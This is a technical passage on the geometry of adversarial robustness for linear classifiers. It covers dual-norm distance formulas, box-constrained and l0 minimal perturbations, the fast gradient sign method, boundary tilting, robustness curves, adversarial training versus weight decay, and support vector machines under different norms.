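Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) use this dual norm in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* to find the worst case for a linear classifier. When the inputs have covariance Σ, the dual norm √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the score. The Mahalanobis distance to the boundary is therefore the score divided by its standard deviation.

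With the standard deviations above and no correlation, wᵀΣw is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.57, and the distance is 3/√0.57 ≈ 3.97. If the first two features have a correlation of 0.5, wᵀΣw falls to 0.41 and the distance rises to about 4.69. The weights of these two features have opposite signs, so lowering the score means moving the features in opposite directions, which positively correlated features seldom do.

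The choice of norm can also change how many decisions count as certified. Erdemir and colleagues tested a spam-detection network on 1,000 spam accounts, using a perturbation limit of 0.3 under each norm. About 35% of the accounts were certified under the uniform norm and 80% under the Mahalanobis norm. The network was the same in both cases, so the higher figure doesn't mean the network is more robust.

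### Keeping the input within its range

With the correlation of 0.5, the minimal perturbation lowers the third feature by about 1.83, from 1 to about −0.83, which isn't allowed if features must stay between 0 and 1. The l_1 solution from the previous section also breaks this limit, since it takes the first feature to −0.25.

A box constraint requires each changed feature to stay between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. These limits usually apply to the original features, so one should undo the preprocessing first. Hein and Andriushchenko showed how to find the minimal perturbation under a box constraint for p = 1, 2 and ∞ in time proportional to d log d for d features, which is the time it takes to sort d numbers.

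Assume that the score s is positive. (If it is negative, reverse the signs of w and b.) Each feature should again move against the sign of its weight. Let m_i be the room it has in that direction, which is x_i − l_i for a positive weight and u_i − x_i for a negative one. If a_i is the distance that feature i moves, the problem is to find

0 ≤ a_i ≤ m_i with Σ|w_i|a_i = s

such that the vector a has the smallest possible norm. In the running example, x = (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the weights are (4, −2, 1), so the rooms are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

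The first step is to check whether a solution exists. Using all the room lowers the score by Σ|w_i|m_i. In the example, this is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is more than the score of 3, so an allowed input can reach the boundary. If the total were less than s, no allowed input would reach the boundary and every radius would be certified. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe the same test geometrically. The lowest score in the box is always at a corner, so if that corner is on the original side of the hyperplane, the whole box is on that side too.

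For the **l_∞ norm**, every feature moves by the same amount t, as in the problem without limits, unless it reaches its limit m_i first, so a_i = min(t, m_i). The total decrease in the score, Σ|w_i| min(t, m_i), grows with t, and its slope changes only where t equals one of the m_i. We can therefore find t by sorting the m_i, locating the interval in which the decrease reaches s, and solving one linear equation there.

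In the example, the unconstrained answer t = 3/7 is smaller than every m_i, so the box changes nothing. If the first feature started at 0.3, the box would matter. The score would be 2.2, and the unconstrained distance 2.2/7 ≈ 0.314 would exceed the 0.3 by which the first feature can decrease. That feature would stop at 0 after lowering the score by 1.2. The other two, with a combined weight of 3, would have to lower it by the remaining 1.0, so t would rise to 1/3.

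Under the **l_1 norm**, the feature with the largest absolute weight still moves first. When it reaches its limit, the feature with the next largest absolute weight moves, and so on. The last feature to move goes only as far as necessary. Any other plan changes a feature while a more effective one still has room, and moving that change to the more effective feature would reduce the total.

In the example, moving the first feature by 0.5 lowers the score by 2, and moving the second by 0.5 lowers it by the remaining 1. The minimal perturbation is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and the l_1 distance rises from 0.75 to 1.0.

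Under the l_2 norm, the smallest perturbation moves feature i by a_i = min(λ|w_i|, m_i), where m_i is the feature's limit and λ is the same for all features. Moving feature i slightly further increases the squared norm in proportion to a_i and lowers the score in proportion to |w_i|, so the increase in squared norm per unit of score is proportional to a_i/|w_i|. If two features below their limits had different ratios, moving the one with the lower ratio further and the other less would give the same score with a smaller perturbation. All features below their limits must therefore have the same ratio, λ. A feature at its limit can have a lower ratio because it can't move any further.

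Feature i reaches its limit when λ = m_i/|w_i|. In the example these thresholds are 0.125, 0.25 and 1. The unconstrained solution has λ = 1/7 ≈ 0.143, which is past the first threshold, so the first feature's change is capped at 0.5 and lowers the score by 2. The other two must lower it by the remaining 1, so λ(2² + 1²) = 1 and λ = 0.2. The minimal perturbation is (−0.5, 0.4, −0.2), and its length is √0.45 ≈ 0.671.

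| Norm | Distance without limits | Distance within [0,1]³ | Minimal perturbation within [0,1]³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 0.750 | 1.000 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| l_2 | 0.655 | 0.671 | (−0.5, 0.4, −0.2) |
| l_∞ | 0.429 | 0.429 | (−0.429, 0.429, −0.429) |

The same argument extends to every p between 1 and ∞, with a_i = min(t|w_i|^(q−1), m_i).

The paper has two errors that matter when implementing these methods. The last line of its l_∞ algorithm swaps the cases for positive and negative weights, although the proof has them correct. For l_2, the search should stop at the last threshold before the score reaches zero, but the text of the proof describes a threshold past that point.

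### Why clipping is not enough

A simpler approach is to compute the unconstrained perturbation and then clip the result, replacing each value outside the box with the nearest allowed one. Hein and Andriushchenko report that the main attack methods of the time did this. In the example, the unconstrained l_2 solution leads to the point (−0.071, 0.786, 0.857). Clipping sets the first feature to 0, which raises the score from 0 to 4 × 0.071 ≈ 0.29, so the decision doesn't flip.

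For the l_2 and l_∞ norms, clipping a longer unconstrained step gives the exact solution. Lengthening the l_2 step from λ = 1/7 to λ = 0.2 and then clipping it gives the exact solution (−0.5, 0.4, −0.2). A longer step doesn't help in the l_1 norm, because the unconstrained step changes only the first feature and the clipped score is 1 however long the step is. Lowering the score further requires changing a second feature.

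The unconstrained radius |s|/||w||_q is still a sound certificate when the input is limited to a box, although it may not be exact. The box only rules out perturbations, so it can't make the smallest one that flips the classifier any smaller. The same holds for any other restriction on the input, such as requiring a feature to be a whole number.

Ignoring the box can still make the certified radius noticeably smaller. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) computes certified radii for neural networks from distances to many hyperplanes. Taking the pixel range into account increased these radii by 20% on average.

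A search for the nearest hyperplane can skip some of the box problems, and the same method works for the rival classes of a classifier with several classes. The search first computes all the unconstrained distances and sorts them from smallest to largest. It then solves the box problems in that order and stops when the best answer so far is no larger than the next unconstrained distance. None of the remaining rivals can do better, because the box can only increase their distances.

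In the example with classes A, B and C, suppose both features must stay in [0,1]. The input (1, 1) is already at the upper limits, so the second feature can't increase to help close C's gap of 2. The first feature has to close it alone, with a weight difference of 3, so C's l_∞ distance increases from 0.5 to 2/3. This is still less than B's unconstrained distance of 1, so solving the box problem for B is unnecessary.

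### Counting the changed features

Sometimes only the number of changed features matters, not the size of each change. An attacker might control a few pixels completely, or a few sensors might fail and return arbitrary values. The number of changed features is usually called the l_0 norm, although it isn't a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double the count.

Hölder's inequality has no version for the number of changed features. If a feature has no limits and its weight is non-zero, changing it alone can move the score by any amount, so no constant times the number of changed features can bound |w·δ|, and one feature is always enough to flip the prediction. The minimum can exceed one only with a box constraint, which limits the range of each feature.

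Feature i can lower the score by at most |w_i|m_i, the size of its weight times the room it has to move. A changed feature counts once however far it moves, so each one may as well go to its limit. We can find the smallest number of features that must change by sorting the values |w_i|m_i from largest to smallest and adding them until the total reaches s. No other set of the same size can lower the score by more, so this greedy method is exact.

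In the running example these values are 2, 1 and 1. Changing one feature can lower the score by at most 2, which is not enough to flip the decision. Changing two can lower it by up to 3, which brings it to exactly zero, so a strict flip requires changing a third feature. In the l_p norms, going from the boundary to a strict flip requires only an arbitrarily small extra change, provided that some feature still has room.

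The order can differ from the one in the l_1 problem, which depends only on the weights. If the first feature started at 0.1, it could lower the score by only 0.4, so it would come last here. It would still come first in the l_1 problem because its weight is the largest.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends this rule to any box and to colour images. Earlier work had stated it for single-channel inputs between 0 and 1. Changing a colour pixel counts as one change even if all three channels change, so the pixel's contribution is the sum of its three channels' contributions. A similar rule applies to text if the score is a sum of one term per word. A word's contribution is then the largest decrease in the score that any permitted replacement can cause.

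The set of inputs that differ from x in at most t features isn't convex, because a point halfway between two of them may differ from x in up to 2t features. The paper shows that the smallest convex set containing it is the intersection of the box with a polytope similar to an l_1 ball. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so the greedy method is exact for both sets.

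Using the box or the polytope alone gives a looser bound than using both. One of their examples is the function 2y_1 − 3y_2 + 7y_3 at the point (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where its value is 3.95. Each input must stay between −1 and 1, and at most two may change. Changing y_1, y_2 and y_3 can lower the function by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively, so the minimum comes from changing y_2 and y_3 and is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. The box alone allows all three inputs to change and gives −12. The polytope alone gives 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, because it allows y_3 to move twice as far as its range permits.

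## What the choice of norm does in high dimension

The running example has three features, and its l_1, l_2 and l_∞ distances to the boundary are within a factor of two of each other. A small greyscale image has hundreds of features, so the l_1 distance can be hundreds of times the l_∞ distance for the same classifier and input.

### How far apart the radii can be

For any vector w with d components,

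||w||_∞ ≤ ||w||_2 ≤ ||w||_1 ≤ √d ||w||_2 ≤ d ||w||_∞

The first inequality holds because the largest squared component is one term of the sum of squares. The second holds because squaring Σ|w_i| gives the sum of squares plus nonnegative cross terms. The third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the vector of absolute weights and a vector of d ones, which has length √d. The last holds because each of the d squares is at most the largest square.

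Let r_p be the l_p distance |s|/||w||_q. Since the norms of w are in the denominator, the order reverses:

r_∞ ≤ r_2 ≤ r_1, with r_2 ≤ √d r_∞ and r_1 ≤ √d r_2

A certified radius in l_∞ therefore also holds in l_2 and l_1, but an l_2 radius of r guarantees a radius of only r/√d in l_∞. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, draw the same conclusions for classifiers with curved boundaries, since the norms of a perturbation satisfy the same chain of inequalities.

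Images of handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Take two classifiers of such images, both with ||w||_2 = 1 and a score of 1:

| Weights | l_∞ radius | l_2 radius | l_1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 equal weights of 1/28 | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 | 1 | 28 |
| one weight of 1, the rest zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, ||w||_1 is 784/28 = 28 and ||w||_∞ is 1/28, so the radii are as far apart as the inequalities allow. Shifting every pixel by 0.036, about 9 of 255 brightness levels, reaches the boundary. An l_1 change of 28 involves at least 28 pixels, even if each goes all the way from black to white or back. The l_2 radius is the same for both classifiers.

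Typical weight vectors resemble the first row more than the second. Franceschi and colleagues show that if w points in a random direction, ||w||_1/||w||_2 approaches √(2/π) √d ≈ 0.8√d as d grows. For 784 features this ratio is about 22, which would make the l_∞ radius about 0.045.

### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect. If a classifier has n features and the average absolute weight is m, shifting every feature by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by

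ε||w||_1 = εmn

The l_∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε regardless of the number of features n, but the perturbation's effect on the score can grow in proportion to n. Researchers had earlier speculated that deep networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they are extremely nonlinear, which doesn't explain why linear classifiers are vulnerable too.

The argument also yields an attack on nonlinear models. Let J be the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an input with a known label, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to the input. For a small perturbation, J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ. Maximising g·δ over all δ with ||δ||_∞ ≤ ε is the dual norm problem again. The maximum is ε||g||_1, and the perturbation that attains it is

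δ = ε sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, which makes it cheap even for a large network.

For logistic regression, the method is exact. With a label y of 1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and its gradient with respect to the input is a negative multiple of yw. The attack is therefore δ = −εy sign(w). If the input is correctly classified, δ points in the same direction as the minimal l_∞ perturbation and moves the input across the boundary exactly when ε exceeds the l_∞ radius.

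The experiment with 3s and 7s, in which the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, therefore measures how far the digits are from the boundary. About 97% of them were on the correct side but within 0.25 of it, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a large ε is reasonable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a pixel changed by 0.25 still shows whether there is ink.

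At the same ε, a linear classifier of all ten digits had an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, which is nonlinear, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents this as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. The results show at least that a linear approximation is good enough to find harmful perturbations, though the networks could have other weaknesses.

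### Why random noise does so much less

The worst case requires every feature to move in the harmful direction. If each feature instead moves by +ε or −ε at random, w·δ has mean zero and standard deviation ε||w||_2, while the worst-case change is ε||w||_1. For the classifier with 784 equal weights and a score of 1, a worst-case shift of 0.036 per pixel reaches the boundary, but random shifts must be about 0.43 per pixel for 1% of them to flip the decision. This gap disappears when only one weight is non-zero, because half of all random sign patterns move that feature in the harmful direction.

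In the l_2 norm, the gap doesn't depend on the weights. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, consider noise of length η in a uniformly random direction. Only the noise's component along w affects the score. The squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular directions add up to 1, and in a random direction they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The noise therefore typically moves the input only about η/√d towards or away from the boundary, so η has to be of order √d r_2 for the input to reach the boundary.

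For 784 features, their theorem bounds the length at which 1% of random directions flip the decision between 8.6 and 19.2 times r_2. Approximating the component along w by a normal distribution gives √d/2.33, or about 12, times r_2.

Their experiments agree closely. All images were scaled to length 1, and the classifiers were linear support vector machines.

| Task | Features | Average worst-case distance | Average length for 1% random flips | Ratio | √d/2.33 |
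|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s and 5s | 784 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| airplanes and cars | 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |

For noise drawn uniformly from an l_p ball, Franceschi and colleagues prove that the factor is of order d^(1/p) ||w||_q/||w||_2. With p = 2 this is √d again. With p = 1 it is largest, of order d, when only one weight is non-zero, because random l_1 noise spreads its total change over all d features, while the worst-case perturbation changes only the feature with the non-zero weight.

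Rounding error behaves more like random noise than like an attack, so a classifier can tolerate rounding errors far larger than its l_∞ radius. Franceschi and colleagues reduced photographs to 3 bits, and the image classifier VGG-19 gave most of them the same label as before.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar result for linear regression with Gaussian features. If we ignore a fixed share of perturbations, however small, the extra error from the rest shrinks like 1/√d, but the worst-case extra error does not vanish.

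### A limit set by the class means

Fawzi and colleagues also prove a limit on robustness that no choice of weights can beat. The simplest case has two equally common classes, with means μ₊ and μ₋, and a classifier that makes no errors. Then |s| = ys for every input. Averaging ys over both classes cancels the bias and leaves ½w·(μ₊ − μ₋), so the average l_2 distance to the boundary is

½ w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/||w||_2 ≤ ½ ||μ₊ − μ₋||_2

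By Hölder's inequality, the same limit holds in every l_p norm, with ||μ₊ − μ₋||_p on the right-hand side. Classification errors loosen the limit. If the bias is zero, the error rate is R and every input has l_2 norm at most M, the l_2 limit rises by 2MR.

Half the distance between the class means was 0.14 for the 4s and 5s and 0.06 for the airplanes and cars. Individual images were much further apart, with the nearest training image of the other class on average 0.72 away for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. Averaging over varied images makes the classes look more alike, and a linear classifier can use only the difference that remains.

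In a constructed example, each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. Averaged over all line positions, the classes differ only in brightness, so the average l_2 distance from an image to the decision boundary of an error-free linear classifier is at most a√d. For 2 × 2 images and a = 0.05, this bound is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction has an average distance of 0.71, whatever a is.

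### Does dimension by itself make a classifier fragile?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) reject the linear explanation. They point out that the effect of a perturbation and the score both grow with the number of features, so their ratio can stay constant.

To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The l_2 perturbation that caused 99% of the digits to be misclassified had length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

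The distance formula predicts this. Suppose we copy every feature k times, keep the weight on each copy and multiply the bias by k. The score and ||w||_1 both grow by a factor of k, so the l_∞ radius doesn't change. The norm ||w||_2 grows only by a factor of √k, so the l_2 radius also grows by a factor of √k. For the enlarged digits, √k is 200/28, so the formula predicts a length of about 33.

Goodfellow's argument concerns only the denominator of |s|/||w||_1. Adding features lowers the l_∞ radius only if ||w||_1 grows faster than the score, which happens when the added features are individually weak. Göpfert and colleagues discuss Preetum Nakkiran's example, in which every feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. A classifier that adds up 10,000 such features has a typical score of 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 98% of the time. Its typical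 l_∞ radius is 200/10,000 = 0.02. A classifier that uses one feature has a radius of 1 but is right only 51% of the time.

Adding features of the same strength would raise the accuracy but leave the typical radius at 0.02. High dimension therefore lets a classifier be accurate while relying on features that a tiny shift can overwhelm, but it doesn't cause the fragility by itself.

Tanay and Griffin also give an example where a linear classifier has many features but is not fragile. In 100 × 100 images, the left half is random noise and the right half is either all black or all white. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Its l_∞ radius is 0.5, and the minimal perturbation turns the right half grey, so a person would also find the result ambiguous.

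A more general argument that high dimension makes classifiers vulnerable to small perturbations assumes data spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a bound showing that if a classifier makes some errors on such data, many inputs lie within a distance of order 1/√d of an error. The book adds that real data may lie closer to a structured surface of lower dimension, where the bound need not apply.

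### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose instead that fragility comes from the angle of the boundary. Let z be a direction perpendicular to w along which the data hardly vary. Adding a large multiple of z to w and adjusting the bias barely changes any score, so the error rate stays the same. But the norm of the weights grows, so every radius shrinks. If the added part is ten times as long as w, the l_2 radii fall by a factor of about ten.

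They measure the tilt by the angle θ between w and μ₊ − μ₋, the weight vector of the classifier that picks the nearest class mean. This angle connects their account to the class-mean limit, because the average l_2 distance of an error-free classifier is ½||μ₊ − μ₋||_2 cos θ. When they varied the penalty on large weights while training on the 3s and 7s, the angle ranged from 4° with the strongest penalty to 83° with the weakest, where cos θ is about an eighth. Test error was lowest in between, so some tilt improves accuracy, but the most tilted classifiers were less accurate and more fragile than they needed to be.

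Preprocessing can cause an extreme tilt in the decision boundary. Whitening rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, which magnifies directions that had almost none. After whitening, a linear support vector machine had a test error of 1.5%, yet perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels changed its decisions.

The two accounts also disagree about what the perturbations look like. Goodfellow and colleagues write that the one for 3s and 7s has no recognisable connection with the digits. To Tanay and Griffin, it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, so moving along it partly turns one digit into the other. The dual norm can separate these effects if the true label is itself the sign of a linear score with weights w*. A perturbation with w*·δ = 0 leaves the true label alone, and the smallest one of this kind that brings the classifier's score to zero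 has norm

|s| / min over κ of ||w − κw*||_q

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) uses this restricted dual norm. For the half-black and half-white images, w is a multiple of w*, so the denominator is zero and no such perturbation exists.

### Robustness curves

Göpfert and colleagues compare classifiers on a whole dataset by plotting a robustness curve, which shows, for each ε, the share of inputs that are already misclassified or can be made so by a perturbation of norm at most ε. For a linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every input's distance to the decision boundary by the same constant, so it only rescales the curve horizontally.

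The constant depends on the weights, so the ranking of two classifiers can change with the norm. Suppose the classifier with 784 equal weights and the single-weight classifier are both correct on every input. The first has a score of 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.3 on the other half, while the second has a score of 0.2 on all of them.

| Norm | Equal weights, first half | Equal weights, second half | Single weight, all inputs |
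|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 0.0036 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| l_2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| l_1 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

The single-weight classifier is more robust than the equal-weight classifier on every input in l_∞ and less robust on every input in l_1. In l_2, the ranking depends on the radius. At radius 0.15, an attacker can flip half of the equal-weight classifier's decisions and none of the single-weight classifier's. At 0.25, the attacker can still flip only half of the equal-weight classifier's decisions, but can flip all of the single-weight classifier's. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, construct a similar pair of linear classifiers, whose robustness curves cross in l_2 but not in l_∞.

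They find such crossings in neural networks too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 38% under l_∞ attacks of size 1/255, compared with 43% for one trained with a provable bound on its loss. At 8/255 the error rates were 92% and 73%, reversing the ranking. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three leading conferences reported only one perturbation size.

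### What sparse weights change

In the table of two 784-pixel classifiers, concentrating the weights on one pixel raised the l_∞ radius from 0.036 to 1 and did not change the l_2 radius. Sparse weights, which are mostly zero, should therefore help most against l_∞ perturbations. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) tests a version of this idea. It compresses each image x to a shorter vector Wx, either by principal component analysis, whose components usually involve every pixel, or by a sparse variant that keeps about 5% of the weights in each component. A linear classifier with weights u on Wx has weights Wᵀu on the original pixels, and the l_1 and l_2 norms of Wᵀu determine the l_∞ and l_2 radii, respectively.

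On MNIST, under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, accuracy was above 95% with sparse components and below 80% with ordinary ones. At ε = 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. Under l_2 attacks, the two performed similarly for small perturbations, and sparse components did better for larger ones. This fits the larger gain in l_∞ that the formula predicts.

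But the tested models had a small nonlinear network after the compression, so the exact radii don't apply to them. The paper's explanation, that sparsity shrinks both dual norms, is also incomplete. The paper defines the components to have length 1 in both methods, and 100 components of about 39 pixels each can still cover all 784 pixels, so Wᵀu need not be sparse. Even a smaller dual norm enlarges the radius only if the score doesn't shrink as much, as Steunou and colleagues acknowledge.

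### Judging whether a radius is large

The same number means different things in different norms, so a radius needs a yardstick from the data. Risse and colleagues suggest the distance between inputs of different classes. These are the smallest such distances they found, with all features scaled to [0, 1]:

| Dataset | Features | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.16 |
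| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.77 |
| German traffic signs | 3,072 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.46 |

If two inputs with different labels are a distance D apart, a classifier that gets both right can't have a radius above D/2 at both, because the two balls would overlap. An l_∞ radius of 0.036 is small for MNIST, where the limit for the closest pair is 0.44, but slightly too large for the closest pair of traffic signs. A large radius can also be undesirable. If a digit has an l_1 radius of 28 and a digit of another class is only 19 away, the classifier gives both the same label and must get one of them wrong.

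Robustness is harder to compare across norms. Fawzi and colleagues object to comparing an l_∞ ball of radius ε with an l_2 ball of radius ε√d. The l_2 ball contains the whole l_∞ ball and is vastly larger in high dimension, so it is bound to include more images of other classes. They propose using an l_2 ball of equal volume, which has a radius of about 0.48ε√d. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the radius is 1.36 instead of 2.8.

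Even when the l_∞ and l_2 balls have equal volume, neither norm is always better. For nearly black-and-white digits, l_∞ is probably the better choice, since a small limit per pixel prevents any stroke from appearing or disappearing. The l_2 norm is better for a set of pale drawings of sports balls in which every pixel differs by less than 0.11 between any two images. An l_∞ ball of radius 0.11 around the drawing of a basketball includes the drawing of a football, while the l_2 ball of equal volume excludes it.

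## Training a linear classifier for a larger radius

The distance formula depends on the weights, which are set during training. Adversarial training is one way to make a classifier more robust. It replaces each training input with the perturbed input within radius ε that has the highest loss, and minimises the loss on these new inputs. Finding them is hard for a neural network, so they are usually approximated with a few gradient steps. For a linear classifier, Hölder's inequality gives the highest loss within the radius exactly, so no search is necessary.

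### The worst-case loss

Let each training input have a label y of 1 or −1, and let s be its score. The product ys is positive when the classifier is right. Common losses have the form ℓ(ys), where ℓ never increases as ys grows, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes ys smallest. With ||δ||_p ≤ ε, the most that a perturbation can lower ys is ε||w||_q, so the worst-case loss is

ℓ(ys − ε||w||_q)

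The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−ys)) becomes log(1 + e^(−ys + ε||w||_q)). The hinge loss max(0, 1 − ys), which support vector machines use, becomes max(0, 1 − ys + ε||w||_q).

In the running example, the score is 3 and ||w||_1 is 7. If the label is 1 and the l_∞ radius is ε = 0.2, the worst-case value of ys is 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1.6. The logistic loss rises from 0.049 to 0.184, while the hinge loss stays at zero. At ε = 0.3, ys can fall to 0.9 and the hinge loss becomes 0.1.

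Goodfellow and colleagues derived the logistic version for l_∞, but their printed formula also multiplies ε||w||_1 by the label, which would make the perturbation reduce the loss for the negative class. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) corrects the sign. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any convex loss. This holds because perturbations can move the score anywhere between s − ε||w||_q and s + ε||w||_q, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends.

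If ℓ is convex, the worst-case loss is also convex in w and b, so standard solvers can find the global minimum. With several classes, the closed form gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because it lowers every score gap g_j by ε||w_c − w_j||_q, and usually no single perturbation lowers all the gaps by that much at once.

### A term inside the loss or a penalty outside it

Adversarial training resembles weight decay, an older technique that adds a penalty λ||w||_q to the average loss. Both discourage large weights, but the strength of the discouragement differs. Under the penalty, one extra unit of ||w||_q always costs λ. Under adversarial training with the logistic loss, and with ys held fixed, it costs

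ε / (1 + e^(ys − ε||w||_q))

per example. This is nearly ε for a badly misclassified example and nearly zero for one with room to spare. In the running example with ε = 0.2 it is 0.034, and doubling w and b reduces it to 0.008.

The radius r = ys/||w||_q of a correctly classified example shows when the term fades, since

ys − ε||w||_q = ||w||_q (r − ε)

If every training example has a radius above ε, scaling up w and b drives every loss towards zero, and the term's effect disappears. If some example has a radius below ε, scaling up increases its loss, so the term keeps limiting the weights. Galloway and colleagues describe the same expression as a translation and a scaling, where adversarial training subtracts ε from every distance and weight decay controls the factor ||w||_q that multiplies the distances.

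Goodfellow and colleagues considered the fading an advantage and thought l_1 weight decay too pessimistic, especially for networks. Their evidence came from maxout networks trained on handwritten digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. An l_1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%. With smaller coefficients, training succeeded but the penalty brought no benefit.

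Galloway and colleagues object that this experiment shows little about linear models, and they returned to the logistic regression on 3s and 7s. The table gives the model's error rates after different kinds of training.

| Training | Original digits | l_∞ perturbations of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| l_2 weight decay, λ = 0.05, starting from the difference of the average digits | 4% | 59% |
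| l_2 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| l_1 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay therefore helps a linear classifier a great deal, and l_1 decay with λ = 32 lowered the last figure to 25%. The adversarial term remained active at ε = 0.25 because about 29% of the digits still had a radius below 0.25 after training, and under the formula the term stays near full strength for those digits. At ε = 0.5, training failed altogether.

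They nevertheless prefer l_2 weight decay, because the adversarially trained classifier relied on a few pixels. Turning a small number of well-chosen pixels white reduced its accuracy to chance, while the classifier with l_2 decay withstood both kinds of attack reasonably well. But their l_1 weight decay produced weights with the same weakness, so the weakness comes from the norm, not the position of the term. Lowering ||w||_1 relative to the score favours sparse weights, which can give the classifier a small l_1 radius.

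Strong l_2 decay affects the direction of w differently because it keeps all scores near zero, where the logistic loss is almost linear and every example counts about equally. If the classes are equally common, w then points along the difference between the class means. This fits the 4° angle that Tanay and Griffin measured under their strongest penalty.

### The support vector machine in any norm

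Instead of fixing ε in advance, one can ask for the hyperplane with the largest possible radius on the training data. Suppose that some hyperplane classifies every training example correctly. The support vector machine chooses the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible, so it maximises

min over i of y_i(w·x_i + b) / ||w||_q

Yu (2024), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, a set of course notes from the University of Waterloo, derives the usual form for an arbitrary norm. Multiplying w and b by a positive number doesn't change this ratio, so we can scale them until the smallest y_i(w·x_i + b) is exactly 1. The smallest distance is then 1/||w||_q, and maximising it means solving

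minimise ||w||_q subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i

Requiring every value to be at least 1, instead of requiring the smallest to equal 1, doesn't change the solution. If every value were above 1, we could shrink w and b and get a smaller norm.

For example, take one positive input at (3, 1) and one negative input at (−3, −1). By symmetry, b = 0 is optimal, and the constraint becomes 3w_1 + w_2 ≥ 1.

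| Distance measured in | Norm to minimise | Optimal w | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | l_1 | (1/3, 0) | 3 |
| l_2 | l_2 | (0.3, 0.1) | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| l_1 | l_∞ | (1/4, 1/4) | 4 |

Training against l_∞ perturbations puts all the weight on the more informative feature, while training against l_1 perturbations spreads it evenly. Each distance in the table is half the distance between the two inputs in the same norm. Yu proves more generally that the largest possible minimum distance to the decision boundary is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes.

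Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía (2020) describe how to solve this problem in *On ℓp-Support Vector Machines and Multidimensional Kernels*. It is a linear program for l_1 and l_∞ distances, and a second-order cone program for the norms in between that have rational exponents. Solvers handle both efficiently.

This doesn't conflict with Mangasarian's NP-completeness result, which is about minimising the total distance of misplaced points from the plane when no plane separates the classes. For such data, the support vector machine minimises a norm penalty plus the hinge losses, which measure violations in units of the score rather than distance. That substitution makes the problem convex.

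### Where gradient descent ends up

Adversarial training with a fading term has no finite minimum when every radius can exceed ε, so the direction of w depends on the training algorithm. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, determine this direction for gradient descent on the l_∞ version of logistic regression without a bias. It converges to the w of l_2 norm 1 that maximises

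min over i of y_i(w·x_i) − ε||w||_1

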